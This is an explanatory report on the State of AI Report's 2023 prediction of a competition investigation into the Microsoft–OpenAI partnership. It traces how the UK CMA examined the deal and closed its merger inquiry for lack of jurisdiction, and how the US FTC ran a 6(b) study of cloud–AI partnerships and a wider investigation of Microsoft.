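# The State of AI Report's 2023 prediction of a competition investigation into Microsoft and OpenAI

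## What did the report predict, and what had regulators done by then?

The State of AI Report is an annual review of artificial intelligence research, industry, politics and safety by Nathan Benaich, a venture capital investor, and his firm, Air Street Capital. Each edition ends with predictions for the next twelve months. In October 2023 the report predicted that a competition regulator in the United States or the United Kingdom would investigate the deal between Microsoft and OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT. Regulators in both countries then looked into the deal, and a year later the report marked the prediction as correct. Both inquiries were over by March 2025, without either regulator ruling on whether the partnership harmed competition.

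### The prediction

By 2023 the State of AI Report was in its sixth year. Perrigo's *How the AI Landscape Has Shifted Over the Past Year* (TIME, 2023) called it "a popular bellwether for the AI industry". Each autumn its authors grade every prediction on the previous year's list as a hit, partial or miss, with a line of evidence. They gave themselves five out of nine for the 2022 list. The report's *AI predictions for 2027* lists these grades back to the 2018 predictions.

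*State of AI Report* (Benaich, 2023) included this as the sixth of its "10 predictions for the next 12 months": "The US's FTC or UK's CMA investigate the Microsoft/OpenAI deal on competition grounds." The FTC is the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces US competition and consumer protection law. The CMA is the Competition and Markets Authority, the UK's competition regulator. *State of AI Report 2023* (Benaich, 2023) dates the edition to 12 October 2023, so the prediction had until about 12 October 2024 to come true.

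An investigation by either of the two regulators would fulfil the prediction. It had to be about competition, so one about privacy or false statements would not count. But "investigate" can mean almost anything from sending out questions to opening a formal case, and the regulator would not have to find a problem or do anything about it. "The deal" is also vague, since Microsoft and OpenAI had by then signed three successive sets of agreements.

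Benaich and his co-authors gave no reasons for the prediction. The report lists its ten predictions on one slide without commentary, and the launch essay on Air Street Press (2023) gives this one only as "Competition investigations". The politics section covers AI laws, export controls on chips, elections and jobs, but has no slide on competition policy. The closest the report comes to an argument is a slide in the industry section showing that a handful of corporations backed the largest AI funding rounds, including one of $10 billion. That round had just fulfilled the team's prediction from a year earlier that a technology giant would invest more than $1 billion in a company like OpenAI. These large investments may have led them to predict a competition investigation.

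The State of AI Report had made similar predictions before. In 2020, it correctly predicted that the chip company NVIDIA would fail to complete its purchase of the chip designer Arm. In 2018, it incorrectly predicted that the government of a developed country would block an American or Chinese takeover of a leading machine learning company. The 2023 report ends with a disclosure that its authors invest in or advise some of the companies it cites.

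### The partnership in October 2023

The CMA's *Microsoft Corporation’s partnership with OpenAI, Inc* (2025), the decision that closed the British case, describes the terms in detail, with the confidential parts blacked out. OpenAI started in 2015 as a non-profit research organisation. In March 2019 it set up a for-profit subsidiary that could take investors' money but capped their returns at a multiple of what they put in, with anything above the cap going to the non-profit. Microsoft invested $1 billion in July 2019, about $2 billion in March 2021 and $10 billion in January 2023. The CMA withheld the 2021 figure, so the estimate here is based on the $13 billion total it published. These investments made Microsoft the largest investor in OpenAI. The companies signed new contracts with each investment, and the main contract of 2023 runs for about eight years, into 2030.

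Under those contracts, Microsoft was the only supplier of OpenAI's compute, the computing capacity needed to train and run AI models. OpenAI had to buy a series of supercomputers that Microsoft would build for it, and had to host all its models and services on Azure, Microsoft's cloud business.

Microsoft also held an exclusive licence to OpenAI's technology, though OpenAI kept the same rights for itself. The licence only partly covered artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that can match people across most kinds of valuable work). In 2019, Microsoft alone was responsible for turning the partnership's inventions into products. By 2023, both companies could sell products based on OpenAI's models, within limits, and each owed the other a share of the revenue. Under this arrangement, Microsoft put OpenAI's technology into its Bing search engine and Office software.

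Microsoft had limited formal power over OpenAI. It could vote only on matters where a financial investor normally gets some protection. The non-profit controlled strategy and daily management through a company it wholly owned, and OpenAI decided for itself which models to develop. Microsoft had no seat on the board and no right to one. The 2019 and 2021 agreements had allowed it to appoint a director to the non-profit's board, but it never did, and the 2023 agreements did not include that right. Lawyers at Cleary Gottlieb, writing on LexBlog, put Microsoft's stake at 49 per cent, though its voting rights gave it less control than that figure might suggest.

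### Why a regulator might worry

Microsoft had not bought OpenAI, but competition law also covers deals like theirs, because a company can lose its independence without being sold. Suppose OpenAI makes the best models, and other cloud companies and software makers need them to compete with Microsoft. Microsoft could then win their customers without making a better product by getting OpenAI to sell to these rivals late, on worse terms, or not at all, a practice competition lawyers call foreclosure.

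It was the CMA's main concern when it later explained its interest in the partnership. Microsoft was already strong in cloud services, office software and desktop operating systems, all markets where access to good models was starting to matter. The CMA also worried that tying OpenAI to one supplier of the specialised computing that AI needs could affect competition among all suppliers, because OpenAI was potentially a very important customer. Its third concern was that Microsoft and OpenAI both developed models and offered chatbots, and a company that can steer its rival has less reason to compete with it.

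These were risks, and there is also a reasonable case for the partnerships. The CMA accepted that partnerships with cloud companies can give developers scarce resources and help them bring models to market faster. A start-up that cannot pay for its own data centres may become a serious competitor only if a large company funds it. The level of concern depends heavily on how much control the funder gets in return, which is hard to judge from a contract.

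A regulator had also investigated a minority stake before. Frontier Economics' *Competition themes for 2024* (2024) cites the CMA's 2020 investigation of Amazon's investment in Deliveroo, the food delivery company.

### What regulators had already done

Regulators can look into businesses in several ways, all of which people outside the field tend to call investigations. A regulator can study a market to learn how it works and where it might go wrong, without suspecting any particular company. It can review a merger to decide whether a deal between companies would weaken competition. Or it can investigate a company it suspects of breaking the law. By October 2023, there was an example of each related to OpenAI.

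The British market study began on 4 May 2023 and led to a report on 18 September, less than four weeks before Benaich published his prediction, according to the CMA's *AI Foundation Models* (2023). Foundation models are AI systems with broad abilities that developers can adapt to many uses, and the best-known examples are the models behind ChatGPT. CMA staff engaged with more than 70 companies, academics and other groups. In its press release, *Proposed principles to guide competitive AI markets and protect consumers*, the CMA warned that a handful of firms could use such models to gain or entrench market power, and then charge high prices or neglect their products. It proposed seven principles for the industry, two of which bear directly on a deal like Microsoft's: developers should have ready access to key inputs, and companies should not favour their own products or tie one product to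 another in ways that harm competition. The principles were only proposals, but Sarah Cardell, the CMA's chief executive, added that "we are ready to intervene where necessary", which could have been a reason to make the prediction.

The FTC already had an open investigation into OpenAI. In July 2023 it sent the company a 20-page demand for records (Reuters, *US FTC opens investigation into OpenAI over misleading statements*, 2023). According to the law firm Mintz (2023), the FTC wanted to know whether OpenAI had engaged in unfair or deceptive practices over privacy and data security, or over risks of harm to consumers, including harm to their reputations. The inquiry into this suspected illegal conduct could have ended in fines or in a consent decree, a settlement that binds a company to change its behaviour. But it fell under consumer protection law and had nothing to do with Microsoft's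 investment. Without the words "on competition grounds", this three-month-old inquiry might have seemed to settle half the prediction on the day it came out. On competition, the FTC had so far only voiced concerns about generative AI, as Frontier Economics notes it was doing in June 2023.

The conditions for a merger review are stricter. Under UK law, as the CMA's *Microsoft / OpenAI partnership merger inquiry* (2023) sets out, the regulator must decide whether a deal has created a "relevant merger situation" and, if so, whether it may be expected to lessen competition substantially in the UK. Such a situation exists when two businesses have come under common ownership or control and meet a size test, based on either the target's UK turnover or a combined share of supply above 25 per cent.

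Control comes in three levels. The lowest is material influence, the ability to influence a company's policy without determining it. The next is de facto control, the ability to determine its policy in practice without a controlling stake, and the highest is a controlling interest. Moving to a higher level can count as a new merger. The CMA has four months to send a completed merger to an in-depth investigation, counting from the merger or from when it learns the material facts, whichever is later.

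Germany's competition regulator, the Bundeskartellamt, had put the partnership through a similar test before the prediction appeared, but without a public announcement, as the lawyers on LexBlog noted. The Bundeskartellamt's *Case summary of 15 November 2023* (2023) dates the decision to September, but the result was not yet public when the State of AI Report came out in October. There was a public hint on 21 September, when *Watch out for AI cooperation agreements that are really mergers* (Gil, 2023) reported that Andreas Mundt, the head of the Bundeskartellamt, had warned that partnerships between large technology companies and AI start-ups might effectively be mergers, and had mentioned Microsoft's.

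The Bundeskartellamt's *Cooperation between Microsoft and OpenAI currently not subject to merger control* explains why Mundt's office nevertheless did not intervene. The test in German law is whether one company has gained material competitive influence over another, and the office assumed that Microsoft had done so in 2019, or in 2021 at the latest. But the companies had to notify the deal only if OpenAI also had substantial activities in Germany, and it had no substantial activities there until 2023. Microsoft already had its influence by then, and the office did not find that the January 2023 investment had increased it. Mundt said that the office would have to look again if that influence grew.

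The CMA had reached nearly the same conclusion seven months earlier, but disclosed this only in a footnote to the decision it published in April 2025. Microsoft had sent a briefing note on 1 February 2023 to the CMA's mergers intelligence staff, who watch for deals worth reviewing, and they chose not to investigate. They thought Microsoft had probably had material influence over OpenAI since July 2019, and that the new agreements did not change that. They had not considered the original investment worth a case in 2019, when the AI sector was at a much earlier stage and OpenAI was selling nothing in the UK, and too much time had since passed to review it.

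In both countries, Microsoft gained its influence when OpenAI was too small to interest the merger authorities, and by the time OpenAI was large enough, there was no new influence to review. Benaich and his colleagues had good public evidence that regulators were uneasy about such deals, but they could not have known that one of the two regulators they named had already considered this deal and decided not to act. The CMA could now open a merger case only if Microsoft appeared to have gone from influencing OpenAI's policy to determining it. Five weeks after the prediction, OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, who returned within days with Microsoft's public backing. This gave the CMA grounds to ask whether Microsoft now determined OpenAI's policy.

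## What did the CMA investigate, and why did it close the case?

### Altman's dismissal and return

On 17 November 2023 the board of OpenAI's non-profit dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive and removed him and Greg Brockman, the company's president, from the board. Before this, the board had six members: Altman, Brockman and the chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, who all worked at OpenAI, and three independent directors, Helen Toner, Tasha McCauley and Adam D'Angelo. The directors did not consult Microsoft, and told it of the decision less than an hour before announcing it.

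According to the CMA, Microsoft reacted quickly. Late on 19 November it announced that it had hired Altman to lead a new AI research lab. The next day a large majority of OpenAI's staff threatened in an open letter to resign and join Microsoft unless the board reinstated Altman and then stepped down. On the morning of 21 November Microsoft confirmed that it would hire anyone from OpenAI who wanted to join. That evening OpenAI announced that Altman would return as chief executive. Toner and McCauley would leave the board, and Bret Taylor, a technology executive, and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, would join it. In December Microsoft gained the right to send a non-voting observer to the board.

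The campaign group Foxglove argued in *Microsoft's "partnership" with OpenAI* that Microsoft had forced OpenAI's board to take back its chief executive, so Microsoft's $13 billion had clearly bought it power. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, disagreed in a post that Silicon UK's *UK Regulator Begins Scrutiny Of Microsoft Partnership With OpenAI* reproduced. He wrote that the only change was Microsoft's observer seat on OpenAI's board, which was very different from Google's purchase of the British AI company DeepMind.

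### Fifteen months of preparation and a one-day inquiry

On 8 December 2023, less than three weeks after Altman's return, the CMA published an invitation to comment, a request for outside views on a possible merger. The CMA asked whether the partnership, including the recent events, had created a relevant merger situation and, if so, how this might affect competition in the UK. Anyone could reply until 3 January 2024. This step came before any formal "phase 1" investigation, the first stage of a merger review, which has a fixed deadline (CMA, 2023). The CMA would start phase 1 only once it had the information it needed from the two companies, which could take months to collect.

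The CMA's inquiry took almost fifteen months. It sent both companies section 109 notices, which are compulsory demands for documents or information. OpenAI answered notices in December 2023 and in March, April and October 2024, and Microsoft answered them in March and October 2024. CMA staff read internal documents from the week of Altman's dismissal and from the negotiations that led to the 2023 agreements. Both companies also submitted arguments, Microsoft as late as 13 January 2025.

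On 4 March 2025 the CMA gave notice that it had enough information to begin phase 1 of its merger inquiry. Phase 1 would start the next day and could run until 2 May, according to the CMA's *Microsoft Corporation and OpenAI, Inc. partnership merger inquiry* (2025), but the CMA closed the case on 5 March. *Open and shut?*, by lawyers at Macfarlanes, notes that the inquiry technically lasted one day.

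The CMA had handled another Microsoft partnership in the same way. In early 2024 Microsoft agreed to supply compute to Mistral AI, a French developer, to offer its models on Azure and to invest €15 million in it. According to the CMA's *Microsoft / Mistral AI partnership merger inquiry* (2024), the invitation to comment ran from 24 April to 9 May 2024, the formal launch came on 16 May and the decision on 17 May. In both cases the CMA did its work beforehand and opened the formal stage when it was ready to decide, so the short formal stage was not a sign that it had suddenly lost interest.

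The Mistral case was much easier to decide. According to the CMA's *Microsoft Corporation’s partnership with Mistral AI* (2024), Microsoft's investment would convert into less than 1 per cent of Mistral's shares, with no board seat or special votes. Microsoft supplied a fairly small part of Mistral's compute, and Mistral was free to sell its models through Amazon and others. The CMA found that Microsoft did not have even material influence over Mistral. It added that a compute contract could create such influence by making a developer dependent on the supplier, for example through exclusivity or limits on how the developer could sell its technology. OpenAI's contracts with Microsoft included both exclusivity and limits of this kind.

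### Why only a change of control would count

In UK merger law, control concerns a company's policy, meaning its strategy and how it behaves in the market. An investor may have material influence over that policy if it can veto proposals, but it has de facto control only if it can determine the policy.

In May 2024 Microsoft acknowledged to the CMA that it had held material influence over OpenAI since 2019. The admission did Microsoft little harm, because the CMA's four-month limit for acting on that influence had long passed.

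The four-month time limit is not always so strict. Google's partnership with the AI developer Anthropic began with well-publicised deals, but according to the law firm Weil, the CMA argued that an unpublished side letter, renewed in August 2024, had restarted the four months. That argument would not have been enough with OpenAI, because a new document matters only if it brings a new level of control, and Microsoft had already had material influence over OpenAI for years.

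The CMA could therefore continue the case only if Microsoft had moved up to de facto control of OpenAI. Even then, it would have had to show that the deal met the size test and the time limit before it could consider harm to competition.

The CMA's guidance sets no clear line between the two levels. Under it, staff look at how a relationship works in practice, including votes, board seats, supply contracts and financing. Influence can be strong without becoming control, so two careful officials could reach different conclusions from the same evidence.

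### The evidence

The CMA examined whether Microsoft controlled OpenAI through its funding and role in governance, its supply of compute, and its rights to OpenAI's technology. The published decision redacts some of the facts on which the CMA based its findings.

Microsoft had few formal governance rights, but its position as the largest investor gave it regular access to OpenAI's senior managers. The CMA also found cases in which Microsoft had used that position to exert considerable influence over OpenAI's commercial policy.

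The events of November 2023, which had led to the case, were weak evidence that Microsoft controlled OpenAI. The CMA concluded that Microsoft was "an influential actor, rather than a driver of these events". The board's reasons for dismissing Altman had nothing to do with Microsoft. Afterwards Microsoft dealt mainly with Altman and his managers, and had hardly any direct contact with the directors. Altman might not have returned without Microsoft's job offers, but the threat to resign came from OpenAI's staff and executives. Microsoft was consulted on the new board only through Altman, and its view was not decisive.

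Microsoft's influence over OpenAI's governance and funding then weakened. Microsoft gave up its observer seat in July 2024, seven months after gaining it. The non-profit's board grew from four members in December 2023 to ten by January 2025, most of them independent. In October 2024 OpenAI raised $6.6 billion from investors including Thrive Capital, SoftBank, Nvidia and Microsoft, and arranged a $4.4 billion credit line with a group of banks. OpenAI still needed a great deal of money, but it had shown that it could raise some of it from other sources.

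OpenAI's need for compute grew rapidly, and for years it could buy compute only from Microsoft. The CMA found that this gave Microsoft a way to put significant pressure on OpenAI. This dependence had already affected OpenAI's ability to sell its products and to work with some companies that used other clouds.

On 21 January 2025, six weeks before the decision, Microsoft announced looser terms. It would have a right of first refusal on new capacity, and OpenAI could go to another supplier for whatever Microsoft did not provide. Microsoft also let OpenAI build more capacity with others, mainly for research and training. This allowed for the Stargate Project, a venture with SoftBank, Oracle and the investment firm MGX that planned to spend an initial $100 billion on AI infrastructure in the United States. But Microsoft remained the only host for OpenAI's API, which other companies use to build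 OpenAI's models into their own software. Even after these changes, the CMA thought Microsoft's supply of compute gave it a high degree of influence over OpenAI.

The evidence on licensing was mixed. In early 2023 OpenAI asked Microsoft about a plan to work with a company whose software competed with a Microsoft product. The plan did not go ahead, and the other company seems to have built its product on OpenAI's API instead. Apple approached OpenAI in the same period about putting ChatGPT features into its devices, and that deal went ahead. Microsoft cited it as evidence of OpenAI's independence. But the CMA thought Microsoft had been content with the deal, which makes it weaker evidence than a deal made against Microsoft's wishes.

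Microsoft had better examples. In August 2023 OpenAI launched ChatGPT Enterprise, a version for businesses that directly targeted Microsoft's customers. In May 2024 it announced new ChatGPT features that worked with Google Drive as well as Microsoft's rival storage service. Microsoft said OpenAI had decided on its own to support Google Drive.

### How OpenAI changed its account

OpenAI at first told the CMA, in its answers of December 2023 and a briefing paper of May 2024, that Microsoft had neither material influence nor de facto control over it. It said that it alone decided which models to build and how to divide its resources between research, safety work and products. Microsoft, however, admitted that same May that it had material influence over OpenAI.

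In September 2024 OpenAI gave a very different account of Microsoft's position, describing it in relation to five "critical inputs" and giving examples of how Microsoft had used these as leverage. The description is confidential, but the CMA treated the examples as evidence of pressure. OpenAI added that it still wanted to honour the deal Microsoft made when it first invested.

OpenAI may have had its own reasons for the change. By October 2024 the companies were telling the CMA about planned changes to their compute contract, and OpenAI was preparing to restructure its business. OpenAI told the CMA that Microsoft had an incentive to use one of Microsoft's rights over the restructuring to gain more influence. The CMA's interest in Microsoft's power could have helped OpenAI negotiate with Microsoft, its largest investor. However, the CMA also found signs of pressure in Microsoft's internal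 documents, so it did not have to rely on OpenAI's word.

### What the CMA decided

The CMA found that Microsoft had "a high degree of material influence" over OpenAI and used it to align OpenAI's plans with its own. But the CMA did not believe that Microsoft could determine those plans. OpenAI had found new investors, obtained compute elsewhere and pursued business with third parties, sometimes against Microsoft's interests. Without de facto control by Microsoft, there was no new merger, so the CMA had no power to review the partnership.

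The CMA therefore never decided whether the deal met the size test or the time limit, or whether the partnership harmed competition. Alex Haffner, a competition lawyer at Fladgate, said in Computing's *CMA declares Microsoft-OpenAI partnership safe from merger probe* that the CMA had decided on "purely procedural grounds". That describes the result fairly, but the CMA had to examine the relationship in depth to reach it.

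The CMA also judged the partnership as it stood in March 2025, and gave particular weight to the new compute terms. It did not say what it would have decided under the old ones. Macfarlanes suggests the companies may have changed some terms in response to the investigation. A simpler explanation for the compute changes is that OpenAI needed more computing capacity. Either way, the case for control was stronger before January 2025 than when the CMA ruled.

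### Government pressure and delay

Critics thought politics had decided the case. In January 2025 the government removed the CMA's chair, Marcus Bokkerink, because it was unhappy with his response to its call for ideas on economic growth. It made Doug Gurr, a former head of Amazon UK, interim chair, and in February told the CMA to favour growth and investment. Rosa Curling of Foxglove complained in the BBC's *UK competition watchdog drops Microsoft-OpenAI probe* that the CMA had delayed its decision for over a year, then found nothing wrong within weeks of Gurr's arrival. She said large technology companies had persuaded the prime minister to "defang" the regulator.

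There are good reasons to doubt that pressure changed the result, despite the suspicious timing. In 2024, while Bokkerink was chair, the CMA had already closed similar cases involving Microsoft, Amazon and Google for lack of jurisdiction. Weil counts four such results in five AI partnership cases. In the fifth, over Microsoft's hiring of most of the staff of the AI company Inflection, the CMA had jurisdiction but found no competition problem.

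The European Commission, which the British government did not influence, had reached a similar view of Microsoft and OpenAI in April 2024. Fortune (2024) reported the following month that EU regulators saw no need for a formal investigation because the partnership fell short of a takeover.

The CMA's reasons also fit the evidence it published. But because there is no clear line between influence and control, a more willing regulator might have continued the case. Macfarlanes thought the CMA may have been relieved to avoid a contentious review when the government wanted growth.

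Joel Bamford, who signed the decision as the CMA's head of mergers, wrote on LinkedIn that it should not be read as giving the partnership "a clean bill of health". He responded to complaints about the delay by saying that the case was complex, that the companies kept changing their arrangements, and that both they and the CMA wanted to keep talking as this happened (ITPro, *The CMA just dropped its probe into the Microsoft–OpenAI deal*).

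This explains some of the delay, but Weil, which advised Microsoft in the case, objected that businesses had spent between two and fifteen months under investigation before learning that the CMA had no power over their deals. Weil wanted a more restrained regulator, but Foxglove, which wanted a tougher one, also had reason to complain about the wait. On 17 March 2025 the government announced that it would consult on changes to merger law, including the uncertain test for material influence.

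### Did later changes bring the CMA back?

Microsoft and OpenAI have rewritten their agreement twice since the case closed. In October 2025 OpenAI turned its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation, a company with ordinary shares and a stated public purpose. Microsoft (2025) valued its stake of roughly 27 per cent in the new company at about $135 billion. In April 2026 Microsoft (2026) announced the second revision, which ended its exclusive licence and let OpenAI sell all its products through any cloud provider.

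| Term | January 2023 | January 2025 | October 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New compute for OpenAI | Microsoft only | Microsoft has first refusal, with exceptions | No right of first refusal | No right of first refusal |
| Cloud for OpenAI's API | Azure only | Azure only | Azure only, except for US national security customers | Any cloud |
| Microsoft's licence | Exclusive, with exceptions | Exclusive, with exceptions | Exclusive until artificial general intelligence | Non-exclusive, until 2032 |
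| Revenue sharing | Both companies pay | Both companies pay | Continues until experts confirm artificial general intelligence | Only OpenAI pays, until 2030 and up to a cap |

Most of these changes make OpenAI less dependent on Microsoft, so they weaken the case for de facto control. OpenAI still has large commitments to Microsoft, including a promise in 2025 to buy another $250 billion of Azure services. Microsoft's new shares were a possible reason for the CMA to look at the case again, since it had said in its decision that it did not yet know how large Microsoft's stake would be or what rights would come with it. But a 27 per cent stake does not by itself allow Microsoft to determine OpenAI's policy.

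Microsoft also reportedly considered suing OpenAI and Amazon over a $50 billion cloud agreement that some at Microsoft thought broke its exclusive rights (Quartz, 2026). If Microsoft had controlled OpenAI's policy, it could have stopped the agreement without going to court.

The CMA does not appear to have opened a new merger inquiry into the partnership. It has instead turned to Microsoft's own products, using powers from a 2024 digital markets law that let it give a company "strategic market status" in a particular digital activity and then intervene in how the company does business. Macfarlanes had expected the CMA to use these powers on cloud services, but Macfarlanes' *CMA decision to shelve cloud services SMS investigations raises questions* reports that in March 2026 the CMA chose not to pursue Microsoft and Amazon there for the time being.

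The CMA opened a case on Microsoft's business software in May 2026, and in October proposed giving the company strategic market status in that area, according to its *Business software and cloud services* (2026). The CMA's *Microsoft’s business software ecosystem* (2026) sets a deadline of 13 February 2027 for the final decision. Office software was one of the markets where the CMA had worried that Microsoft could use OpenAI's models against its rivals. Under the new powers, the CMA can act in that market without showing that Microsoft controls OpenAI.

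## What did the FTC examine, and what came of it?

On 25 January 2024, about seven weeks after the CMA's invitation to comment, the FTC ordered Microsoft, OpenAI, Amazon, Anthropic and Google's parent company, Alphabet, to answer questions about their AI partnerships. The CMA had to show that Microsoft controlled OpenAI before it could consider whether the partnership harmed competition, but the FTC chose a kind of inquiry without that requirement.

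### How a 6(b) study works

Section 6(b) of the FTC Act lets the agency require a company to answer written questions about its business, its conduct and its relations with other companies, even if the agency does not suspect it of anything. The FTC's *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), the staff report on this study, gives examples of earlier 6(b) studies. They include tobacco studies that have gone on for decades and a study published in 2021 that counted 616 acquisitions that five large technology companies had not reported to the competition authorities in advance.

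In an enforcement investigation, FTC lawyers can recommend a complaint against a company, and the commissioners then vote on whether to bring one. A 6(b) study usually ends in a report and cannot by itself lead to a fine or undo a deal, though the FTC can use what it learns in later cases.

The FTC's commissioners voted 3-0 to issue the orders and gave the companies 45 days to respond. The companies were still supplying material in September. The study covered Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's separate partnerships with Anthropic. According to press reports, these were the three largest partnerships of their kind.

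The FTC asked for the contracts and the reasons behind them. It also asked how much influence each company had over its partner, including over product launches, prices and hiring. It requested senior managers' analyses of how the deals might affect competition, and their documents since January 2022 on exclusivity, privileged access and the supply of cloud services. The companies also had to hand over anything they had given other governments on these subjects, which would include what Microsoft and OpenAI told the CMA.

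It was not yet clear whether the FTC would handle any enforcement investigation of Microsoft and OpenAI. The FTC and the Justice Department share enforcement of US competition law and normally agree which of them will investigate a company. Politico reported in January 2024, days before the orders, that both agencies were interested in OpenAI and were still discussing which of them could investigate it. In June 2024, the New York Times reported that they had agreed that the FTC would take Microsoft and OpenAI and the Justice Department would take the chip company Nvidia.

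### What the contracts contained

The FTC published its staff report on 17 January 2025. To protect trade secrets, the staff removed names and blacked out passages, so it is often unclear whether a term or remark belongs to Microsoft and OpenAI or to one of the Anthropic partnerships. For the sums involved, they relied on press reports and company statements:

| Partnership | Investment | Developer's commitment to buy cloud services |
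|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and OpenAI | $13.75 billion | "Billions" |
| Amazon and Anthropic | $8 billion | At least $4 billion, not counting any commitment made with the latest $4 billion investment |
| Google and Anthropic | $2.55 billion | At least $3 billion |

The cloud companies' investments gave them large stakes in the developers and a share of their revenue. Microsoft's share of OpenAI's profits was reportedly capped at $92 billion. Internal documents show that some of the companies had considered that a cloud company might one day buy its partner outright, though others were less keen on the idea.

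The cloud companies' rights to influence their partners varied. At least one partnership let the cloud company's executives advise the developer, and at least one gave the cloud company advance notice of important decisions. Microsoft had never used its right to appoint an OpenAI director, but the staff pointed out that Reid Hoffman, a technology investor, sat on both companies' boards for more than three years, until March 2023.

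Some contracts also limited what a developer could do with other companies. In at least one case, the developer had to keep the models on its partner's cloud as good and as current as those it sold directly, so it could not attract customers to its own service by releasing new models there first or offering much better versions.

The partners also shared resources and information. The developers got discounted compute, technical support and, in some cases, potential access to training data from the cloud company's products. Multiple cloud companies got access to their partners' core technology, and one planned to train its own models on the output of its partner's models. At least one partnership allowed the companies to place engineers on each other's teams, and one company called these employees "the primary vehicle" for passing on technical knowledge. At least one cloud company could see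 how many customers its partner had, and one tracked its partner's revenue weekly.

For Microsoft, the value of this access was already public. Days after OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said in an interview that if OpenAI disappeared, Microsoft would have the rights, people, compute and data to carry on the work. His statement shows how little Microsoft thought it would lose if OpenAI failed, though it does not show that Microsoft controlled OpenAI.

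### How an investment comes back as revenue

FTC staff used the term "circular spending" for investments that return to the investor as payments for cloud services. The amounts for Microsoft and OpenAI are not public, but Amazon's deal with Anthropic is an example of the practice.

In September 2023 Amazon agreed to invest up to $4 billion in Anthropic, and Anthropic reportedly agreed to spend $4 billion on Amazon's cloud over five years. If both companies spent the full amount, Amazon would receive as much in cloud sales as it had invested, and it would still own its stake in Anthropic.

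Amazon still has to pay for the chips, buildings and electricity it uses to provide the cloud services. If these cost 60 cents for every dollar of sales, a figure chosen only for illustration, the whole deal would really cost Amazon $2.4 billion. An investor with no cloud business would have to pay the full $4 billion for the same stake.

A cloud company also risks less if the developer fails. One company wrote in an internal document that it could resell or use the computing capacity it had built for its partner, and would at least recover the cost of the equipment.

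None of this necessarily harms competition, since Anthropic needed a great deal of compute and would have had to buy it from someone. But other cloud companies cannot compete for money that a developer has already promised to its investor, and a developer that needs more funding may find it hard to leave.

At least one cloud company has claimed publicly that its investment and its cloud contract were separate and handled by different teams. The internal documents cast doubt on this. One cloud company's list of reasons for its partnership began with the opportunity for a large cloud commitment.

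### The three areas to watch

The FTC's staff named three ways in which the partnerships might affect competition, and called them "areas to watch".

The first was access to compute and skilled staff. The cloud companies supply compute to many AI developers, own stakes in a few of them, and build their own models, so they might have a reason to keep scarce chips from their partners' rivals. There was certainly a shortage. In 2023 one cloud company wrote that it could not serve a growing number of start-ups that needed chips for short periods. But high demand alone could explain the shortage, and the FTC's staff did not show that any cloud company had held back chips to hurt a competitor.

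A second concern was that developers might find it too costly to change cloud companies. Contracts are one obstacle, and the technology is another. OpenAI agreed to move its services to Azure in July 2019, and changes to its public code suggest it was still moving them 17 months later. Software written for one type of AI chip may not work on another, and Amazon and Google offer their own chips only through their own clouds. A developer that relies on those chips would have to change chips to leave that cloud.

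The third was sensitive information. All three cloud companies sell AI models that may compete with their partners', and they could use what they learn from a partner to improve their own models. They also host models from many other developers and can see which ones customers use. One company's internal document raised the risk of cloud companies "cloning" their partners' research.

These concerns largely match the CMA's, but the FTC's staff did not test them. The staff wrote that their report was not a formal legal or economic analysis and that they had not assessed whether anyone had broken the law. Their evidence came only from the five companies and public sources, and judging the effect on competition would have required information from others in the market. The views were the staff's and not necessarily the commissioners'.

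Part of the report was soon out of date. Four days after publication, Microsoft loosened the exclusive cloud terms that the staff had described.

### Ferguson's partial dissent

Andrew Ferguson, a Republican commissioner who was about to become the FTC's chair, voted to publish the report but objected to the section on areas to watch. He wrote in *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (2025) that Congress, state officials and the public deserved to know how the partnerships worked. He thought the companies' internal documents added to what was already known. Melissa Holyoak, another Republican commissioner, joined his statement.

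But he considered the section on areas to watch speculative. The study had taken less than a year and covered only three partnerships, which he thought was too little to support broad conclusions about the industry or even the partnerships themselves. He advised readers to skip the section or "read it with tremendous skepticism".

Ferguson was right that the staff had not shown any harm, as they acknowledged themselves. But a list of possible problems can help an agency decide what to investigate next, as long as nobody mistakes it for findings. Ferguson warned against rushing to regulate AI, but he also wrote that the FTC must make sure large technology companies did not control AI developers in order to weaken future competitors.

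### The wider investigation of Microsoft

The FTC had already opened an enforcement investigation of Microsoft when the staff report came out. Fortune's *Microsoft faces broad antitrust investigation from U.S. FTC* (2024) reported the investigation on 27 November 2024, after FTC officials had spent more than a year informally interviewing Microsoft's competitors and business partners. Arab News' *Microsoft faces wide-ranging US antitrust probe* (2024) reported that Lina Khan, then the FTC chair, approved it shortly before her expected departure. ABC News' *FTC opens Microsoft antitrust investigation* noted that the incoming Trump administration would have to take up the case or abandon it.

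Much of the investigation has little to do with OpenAI. ProPublica reported that the FTC was especially interested in how Microsoft bundles its Office programs with security and cloud services. Competitors also complain that Microsoft's licences make its software more expensive to run on other companies' clouds.

The FTC's investigation also covered Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI. FTC officials asked Microsoft's rivals about the company's exclusive right to run OpenAI's models on its cloud and its share of OpenAI's revenue, according to The Information's *Microsoft’s AI Software Sales, OpenAI Deal Targeted by FTC Probe*.

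*Trump’s FTC moves ahead with broad Microsoft antitrust probe* (Nylen, Sisco and Bass, 2025) described the civil investigative demand that the FTC sent Microsoft in late 2024, which works much like a subpoena. It required records on Microsoft's AI business going back as far as 2016, including what the company spent on training models. Most of the questions were about software licences, and about a third were about AI.

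One of the FTC's two concerns about the OpenAI deal itself was that Microsoft might have structured it as a partnership to avoid a merger review. US law requires companies to notify the authorities before certain large mergers and acquisitions, and Microsoft did not notify them of this deal. The FTC can also challenge a deal after it has closed, without the four-month limit that constrained the CMA.

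The other was that Microsoft cut back its own AI work after investing in OpenAI, which may have removed a potential competitor. In a similar example from the staff report, executives at one unnamed cloud company agreed that it made no sense to "double-spend" on generative AI when they had already invested in a developer. But Nylen and colleagues reported that Microsoft's earlier projects were scattered and had not achieved what Nadella hoped. To show that the cuts harmed competition, the FTC would need evidence that those projects could have become serious rivals to OpenAI's models.

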